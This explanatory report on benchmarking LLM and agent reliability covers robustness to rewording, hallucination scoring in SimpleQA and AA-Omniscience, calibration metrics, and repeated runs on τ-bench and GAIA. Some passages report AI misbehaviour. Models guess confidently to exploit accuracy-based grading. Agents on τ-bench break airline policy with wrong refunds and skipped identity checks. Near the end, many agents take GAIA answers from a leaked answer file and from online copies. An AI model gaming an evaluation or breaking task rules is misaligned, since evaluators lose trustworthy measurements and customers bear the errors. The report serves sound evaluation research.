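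One study tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive to graduate-level science. Each model answered every question under 24 conditions, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random clutter in the text and two sampling temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the 54 pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

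This resembles accuracy on the line in image recognition, and some of the results above agree with it. The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and GPT-4o did equally well when the questions had new names and numbers.

But the 92.4% mostly reflects the contrast between easy and hard benchmarks. Average accuracy was 97% on film reviews and 45% on graduate-level science, so answers to the science questions were likely to be less stable. Someone choosing a model needs to know whether two models that are equally accurate on the same task are also equally robust. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both got about 94% right on a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model gave the same answer in all 24 forms for 78% of the questions, and the smaller one for only 56%.

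Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also point out that models were far more consistent than they would be if errors occurred at random. With random errors, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 forms of a question right only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). On film reviews, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. Random error is an easy standard to beat, though, because some reviews are obvious in any form and a few are puzzling in any form, which is enough to produce much of the difference.

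A model can also be consistent without being accurate. The researchers cite a separate benchmark of questions about tables as further support, and the correlation between accuracy and robustness over its ten datasets is 0.91. On one of those datasets, however, the most robust of 14 models was Llama 3.1 8B, which was consistent because it nearly always failed, getting only 4% of the answers right.

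The claim is therefore a fair rule of thumb for comparing tasks, but it works poorly for comparing models. If it held for both, separate robustness benchmarks would add little to a ranking by accuracy. They are most useful on easy tasks that most researchers have stopped testing, where accuracy can no longer separate the models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that such tasks are ready for deployment, but on their own figures, a company that sorts film reviews with one of these models could see the verdict on 6% to 19% of reviews change with phrasing, clutter or temperature. They tested only light changes to the text and no closed models, and their results don't cover deliberate attacks or agents that receive reworded instructions.

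## Factual questions with the option not to answer in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

An accuracy score counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, though the consequences can be very different. A nurse who gets no answer about a drug dose will look it up, but may act on a wrong one. Reliability therefore depends partly on whether a system warns users when it is likely to be wrong, most plainly by declining to answer.

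OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience in 2025. Both consist of short factual questions and count refusals separately from errors. They are meant to measure hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact.

### How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Suppose system A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. System B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. A is more accurate, at 60% to 50%. But if each error subtracts one point, B scores higher, with 50 − 10 = 40 points to A's 60 − 40 = 20.

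With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and a penalty of *L* points per error, the score is

*c* − *L* · *i*.

A and B tie when 60 − 40*L* = 50 − 10*L*, which gives *L* = 1/3. B is better for anyone for whom an error does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. Plain accuracy sets *L* to zero, which assumes that errors do no harm, though few people who report accuracy state this assumption.

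Declining helps only if a system can pick out the questions it is likely to get wrong. If A declined 40 questions at random, it would on average answer 36 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and its score would drop from 20 to 12.

### SimpleQA's questions and grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's annotators wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, but they could ask which city the couple met in. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team dropped any question on which the two annotators disagreed.

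Annotators saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one reply was wrong. Scores are therefore low by design, and a score of 40% on SimpleQA does not mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. A third annotator later answered 1,000 of the questions, and the team estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the dataset was faulty.

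A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the official answer. A reply counts as incorrect if it contradicts the official answer, even if it is hedged, and as "not attempted" if it neither contains nor contradicts that answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

Their headline number is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions attempted. With *n* questions declined,

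F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. Guessing can help at lower confidence too. An extra attempt adds 1 to the F-score's denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. They suggest penalizing errors instead, which avoids this problem. The last column of the table applies a one-point penalty to some of their results.

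| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

These models are long out of date, but their results show how much a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. GPT-4o comes second on accuracy and on F-score, but last when each wrong answer loses a point. It then ranks below even Claude 3 Haiku, which got one question in twenty right but declined to answer most of the rest.

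### What SimpleQA Verified changed

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, which made its faults matter more. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that a third of all the questions asked for a date. The Google researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps. They removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other, and questions whose source websites restrict how AI developers use their content. They then balanced the topics and types of answer, which left 1,218 questions, and removed 145 of these because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous.

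That is 12%, four times OpenAI's estimate of the share of faulty questions. But the two figures are not comparable, because when Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. Such questions are more likely than others to have a wrong official answer.

This preference may also have affected the ranking, because choosing questions that a model got wrong lowers that model's score and probably the scores of closely related models. The three models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the next two Claude models lost about 4 points each, while GPT-5 gained slightly. The newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed, so the filter did not lower the scores of all related models.

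Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. Each numerical answer now has an acceptable range. The old grader marked a model wrong for giving the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532 when the official answer was 2,111,578. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses.

Two OpenAI models in their results resemble systems A and B. The older o4-mini got 23.0% right and 73.5% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 17.3% right and 23.1% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini's accuracy is almost six points higher, but if each error subtracts one point, GPT-5 mini scores −5.8 and o4-mini scores −50.5.

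### What web search does to the test

In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported a best F-score of 55.6 without web search, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search and other tools, the results were near-perfect. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the original 4,326 questions, so a model with a browser mostly has to find the right page and copy the answer. Used this way, the test measures search and is so easy that it can't distinguish between good systems.

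Haas and colleagues therefore recommend the benchmark only for testing knowledge stored in the model. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) takes the same approach in its recall test. Every answer in that test appears in Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly included in the training data, so a model that fails without search is more likely to have failed to recall the answer than never to have seen it.

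A score without search is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot with search will mislead its users. It is still relevant to whether the chatbot will search when it should. A wrongly confident model may skip a search it needs, and one that does not recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing. Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience measures either failure directly.

### How AA-Omniscience penalises errors

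Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wanted questions closer to professional work. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8). A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. The researchers acknowledge that this might favour GPT-5 and related models. Models answer without tools. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but do not specify how much better.

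With *p* for partially correct answers and *a* for questions declined, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The name is misleading, because the rate is not the share of answers that are false. System B has a rate of 10/50, or 20%, and system A has a rate of 100%. A system with 99 right answers and one wrong one would also have a rate of 100%.

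When AA-Omniscience was released, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% but made fewer errors, and its index score of 4.8 was the highest. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error instead of a full point.

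### Results in 2026

Scores have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model soon took the lead with 13 points, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) still showed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 at the start of November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. A tenth of the original questions are public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, so there is no general sign that developers trained on the public ones.

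Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 means it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. As in the choice between A and B, the ranking depends on the penalty. Carbon leads by eight points when a wrong answer loses a whole point, but with the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable 5.1 would score about 57 and Carbon about 56.

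The hallucination rate needs even more careful interpretation when it is reported alone. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4% and was not among the top three on net score. In earlier Artificial Analysis standings, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that size cannot store many facts, and it presumably declined to answer nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

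### The argument that grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues try to explain why models make things up when they could decline to answer. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be predicted from the rest of the text. If many such facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it, an inference that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that has learned what sentences about birthdays look like will supply dates even for people whose birthdays were missing.

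Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The result applies to models straight after pretraining, whose probabilities closely match the text. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

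*Innovation* (2026) notes that, oddly, under an earlier version of this theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones from the start.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training has not solved the problem because most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. A model that guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines, and developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only a little. They doubt that an extra hallucination test can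 outweigh all the others.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. AA-Omniscience in effect uses 50% without telling the models. Kalai and colleagues want stated thresholds in the main tests of coding, science and so on, not just in tests of hallucination.

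### How well the argument holds up

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on SimpleQA. They gave four models a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy | One point off per error, rule not stated | One point off per error, rule stated |
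|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But scoring that penalizes wrong answers favours the safeguard, whether or not the question states the penalty. Stating the penalty also helps because models adapt to it. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 without any safeguard. But the models did not adapt enough when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question.

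Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so grading with an unstated rule is closer to ordinary use. A model might learn to obey a stated rule in tests and go on guessing elsewhere. They also accept that three grades are crude. A hedged answer may be more useful than a refusal, and a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Giving models web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than no answer when the search finds nothing.

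A more serious gap is that nobody in this experiment trained a model under different scoring rules. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises one safeguard, but not that accuracy benchmarks are a main cause of hallucination. The 2026 results also suggest that developers have a good deal of freedom. Google and Anthropic face much the same public benchmarks, yet Gemini 4 Carbon leaves over a third of AA-Omniscience's questions without a full answer and Claude Fable 5.1 only about a tenth.

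Some benchmarking practice has moved in the direction of the proposal, though not necessarily because of it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general ranking of models. The company also runs multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with an added option to decline.

### Calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score

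If a model states its confidence in an answer, each user can choose how much confidence to require, whereas a refusal reflects a threshold that is already set. Wei and colleagues asked models to give a percentage confidence with each SimpleQA answer, and found that the 2024 models consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. For o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched how often the answer was right.

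Three standard measures describe how good such confidence values are, and they apply equally to an agent's confidence in its own work. Calibration error compares stated confidence with results. The tester puts answers with similar confidence into groups and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a system gives ten answers with 80% confidence and gets six right, the error is 0.2.

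Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a system gives two right answers with confidence of 90% and 60%, and a wrong one with 70%, the right answer has higher confidence in one of the two pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5.

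The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, both at 90% confidence, the squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and 0.9² = 0.81, so its Brier score is 0.41.

The next table applies all three to invented systems that each answer ten questions and get six right.

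| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% on six (all right), 90% on four (all wrong) | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The system that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes their theoretical test of calibration without knowing anything about the language.

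With a penalty of one point per error, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The system that always states 60% would therefore answer every question and score 6 − 4 = 2. The system that states 80% or 40% would answer only the first five and score 4 − 1 = 3, although both systems would get six right if they answered everything.

The system that states 99% or 90% has the worst Brier score because it is far too confident when it is wrong. Yet a user who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 95% would catch all four errors. Its developers could also correct the numbers, since past results would show that the answers given at 90% were wrong. No such correction can help the system that always states 60%, because it gives the same number for right and wrong answers.

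## Repeated runs of AI agents on τ-bench and GAIA

An AI agent takes many steps to finish a task, and a small difference in an early step can change how the task ends. The same agent can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next. The AI company Sierra published τ-bench in 2024. It tests agents in the role of customer service staff, and it introduced a measure of how likely an agent is to succeed at the same task in every one of several runs. GAIA, from 2023, consists of questions that an agent has to answer by searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. In 2026 Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used both benchmarks to measure twelve aspects of reliability in 15 models.

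### Simulated customers in τ-bench

In a τ-bench task, an agent handles one customer's request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes two invented businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its rules on baggage, changes and refunds depend on the type of ticket and the customer's membership level.

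A second language model, originally a version of GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to find all this out by talking to her, check the policy and make the right change to the database.

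When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks the agent's messages for any required facts. In this example, the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent must have mentioned both $54.04 and $41.64. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 if it doesn't.

This scoring is fast and needs no human judgement, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still score 1. The method also works only if each instruction has exactly one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model and inspected the tasks that it rarely or never solved.

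### How pass^k works

The measure that Yao and colleagues introduced, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In other words, it is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes.

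If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, its single-run success rate is 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Researchers who test code-writing models often use a different measure, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Only two of the eight runs failed, so any four runs include a success, and pass@4 is 100%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works, but an airline can't rebook a customer four times and keep the best result.

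Raising the observed 75% to the fourth power would give 32%. This estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different pass^k. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on every task has a pass^4 of 21%. Another that always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 75%. For any agent, the true pass^k lies between its accuracy to the power *k*, when it is equally likely to succeed on every task, and its accuracy, when each task either always succeeds or always fails.

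In the first results, now of historical interest, GPT-4o had a single-run success rate of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. Yao and colleagues present this as evidence that the agent was inconsistent. But if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61⁸). It must have solved many tasks nearly every time, with its failures concentrated in the others.

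The simulated customer's wording also changes from run to run, so pass^k on τ-bench measures both consistency and some robustness to wording. The two are hard to separate.

### GAIA, and where both benchmarks stand

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple for people to understand but tedious to answer. One question is how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial of acne patients, according to a US government website (the answer is 90). A harder one starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent has to identify one of them, find the group he trained with, and work out how many minutes the group member with the least time in space spent there. The questions have three levels, based on how many steps and tools they need, and people took about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. Each answer is a number or a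 few words, so a program can check it by near-exact matching.

In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. The gap has since closed, with a June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard scoring 93.4% on the questions whose answers remain secret, and 87.8% on the hardest level. The entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The organisers have closed the ranking for the questions with public answers, which they call "no longer informative". They also report only the best run, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well a system would do on a second attempt.

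Sierra maintains a leaderboard for τ-bench, but many published scores come from developers testing their own models. According to LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, the best of 23 models scored 70% on the airline tasks, and nobody had independently verified any of the results. In August 2026 AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first on the retail tasks with 91.9%. Steel.dev warns that scores also depend on the prompt, the simulated customer and the number of trials. Even if the 91.9% is accurate, the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 51% to 92%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

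A successor, τ²-bench, adds tasks in which the customer has to act too. In the telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), both the agent and the customer can use tools, as in a technical support call. *Veritas* (November 2026) used 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks to test programs that check agents' work.

### The twelve Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which treat the frequency of failures and their consequences as separate questions. They divided the dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

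| Dimension | Metric | What the testers compare or count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Types of action | How often each run uses each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools |
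| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed and original data formats |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded and original instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination (AUROC) | Confidence on successful and failed tasks |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence on each task and its outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
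| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the worst violation was, on tasks with one |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Newer models have since replaced even the latest of them. Each model ran five times on GAIA's 165 public questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature to zero, so that differences between runs would come only from sources such as rounding in the providers' computers. Reasoning models did not offer this setting.

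The test of robustness to wording used five versions of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and broken sentences. Some versions are easier than the original, although they are meant to be equivalent. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its published rewordings names both France and Paris.

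The environment test changed how the tools presented information, for example by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM or renaming a field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The fault test simulated timeouts, server errors and similar problems in tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

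### Findings by dimension

Results for all 15 agents appear on a public website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.85 if 77% of its tasks ended the same way in all five runs and the rest split four to one. So even for the more consistent agents, the result can change on a fair number of tasks. Agents were better at choosing the same types of action (0.77 to 0.90) than at taking them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78). Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task.

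Resource use also varied between runs. The resource score is e^(−*v*), where *v* is each resource's standard deviation divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. The tracker's page *Benchmark: GAIA* lists resource scores from 0.54 to 0.77, so the standard deviation was typically between about a quarter and three-fifths of the mean. A company that budgets for the average run could often pay much more than it planned.

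Twelve of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more on robustness to faults, but the test was mild. The testers' program gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, then tried up to three times to recover before the agent saw an error. The first, second and third attempts had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, respectively. Going by the published code, an error therefore reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Many tasks would have run without any visible fault, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that an agent can handle an unreliable service.

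Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA, where scores for this metric range from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits how far an agent can go wrong after misreading an instruction. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different search.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence would barely help users decide which results to check.

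Newer models also break fewer rules. On the 26 airline tasks, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance score of 0.36 for that 2024 model, meaning it broke at least one rule on 64% of tasks. According to *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the 2026 model did so on about 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed.

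### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On the tracker, the highest accuracy is 63 percentage points above the lowest, while the highest reliability is only 0.18 above the lowest. But these differences aren't comparable, because reliability has less room to improve. The least accurate agent succeeds about one time in six and already has a reliability of 0.69, so the others could beat it by at most 0.31. The most reliable agent achieves 58% of that possible improvement, while the most accurate agent achieves 76% of the possible improvement in accuracy. Reliability is still behind by this measure, but by much less than in the raw differences.

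The lowest scores are high because a weak agent can do well on several metrics. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks, yet it scored 0.98 for robustness and 0.74 for consistency. It failed most tasks with or without faults and rewordings, and usually failed the same tasks again on the next run.

The overall score also follows accuracy closely. The table shows how each score varies across the 15 agents on the tracker.

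| Score | Lowest | Highest | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Most of the correlation comes from predictability. For every agent on the tracker, the predictability score equals 1 minus the Brier score, so calibration and AUROC affect the total only through the Brier score. The predictability score depends directly on accuracy. An agent that always states 100% confidence has a squared error of 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so its predictability score equals its accuracy. An overconfident agent therefore scores higher when it gets more tasks right, even if it is no better at recognising its failures.

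On the 26 tasks in τ-bench (airline, clean), accuracy rose from 60.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for its GPT-5.5, and overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Better predictability accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reliability gain.

The overall score also depends on how its dimensions are weighted. The gap between the worst and best agents is 0.41 on predictability but only 0.15 on each of the other dimensions, so someone could make progress look fast or slow by choosing the weights. Robustness also has little room to rise, since the lowest score is already 0.84. The claim of slow progress is more convincing for consistency and discrimination, where agents could improve a lot but mostly haven't, than for the overall score.

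In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They fixed the list before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it, though this does not rule out a poor choice of scale. They also accept that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

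Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability makes separate tests of reliability redundant only when accuracy is close to perfect. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think an agent would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. Some critics may think the tests are redundant because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues made a similar argument about language models and reworded questions.

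The tracker supports their reply, but mainly through the separate metrics. Two of its agents have nearly the same accuracy (79.0% and 80.0%) and overall reliability (0.86 and 0.85), but the first scores 0.78 for taking actions in the same order and the second 0.63, and their AUROCs are 0.66 and 0.54. A company that has to audit its agents' work would have good reason to prefer the first.

Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on it but be useless. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or leave out a dimension. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but if the right weights depend on the use, a single equally weighted score is a poor basis for general claims about progress.

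The results also reflect each agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. The study used one scaffold per benchmark, but scores can change greatly with the scaffold. An older Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists the 2025 model o4-mini at 56% with one scaffold and 18% with another, at the same reasoning setting. On *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high setting scored 64% with one scaffold and 36% with another. Nobody yet knows whether reliability varies as much between scaffolds.

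### How the researchers repaired the test

The February 2026 preprint contained a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. With *p* as the share of successful runs of a task, the formula was

1 − *s*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *s*² is the sample variance, a measure of spread that divides by one less than the number of runs. For five pass-or-fail results that aren't all the same, *s*² is always 1.25 times *p*(1 − *p*). The formula therefore gave −0.25 for every task with mixed outcomes, and the software replaced this with zero. A task with four successes in five runs got the same score as one with three.

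Four readers independently reported the problem. The corrected formula is (2*p* − 1)², which gives 0.36 for four successes in five and 0.04 for three. According to the tracker, the mistake came from the choice of variance, but changing only that would still have given every task with mixed results a zero. The observed variance of pass-or-fail results is exactly *p*(1 − *p*), the same quantity it was divided by. The new formula in effect divides by ¼, the largest variance any task can have.

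The old figures are still meaningful as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. According to the blog post, they ranged from 30% to 75%. The new scores are higher partly because near-agreement also earns credit. They are also slightly too high with only five runs. A task on which the agent has an even chance of success should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its average score is 0.20.

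The researchers also found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers. A file containing each question's official answer was in a folder the agent could open. The names of folders holding attachments included the word "GAIA", so the agent could work out which benchmark it was working on and what to search for. Copies of the public questions and answers were also online, and many agents went straight to them. Mialon and colleagues had chosen answers that did not appear in plain text on the web, but this no longer protected the public questions once people reposted them with their answers.

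The Princeton team removed the answers from the file, changed the folder names and blocked common websites that host GAIA. An agent might still find a copy elsewhere, and no change to the scaffold can remove answers that a model saw in training. Some other faults had instead lowered scores. For instance, a missing software component made agents fail every question that came with an Excel spreadsheet. After making these repairs and adding newer models, the researchers still found only small gains in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

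τ-bench had leaks of its own. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one agent from its airline leaderboard because the worked examples in its scaffold included test tasks.

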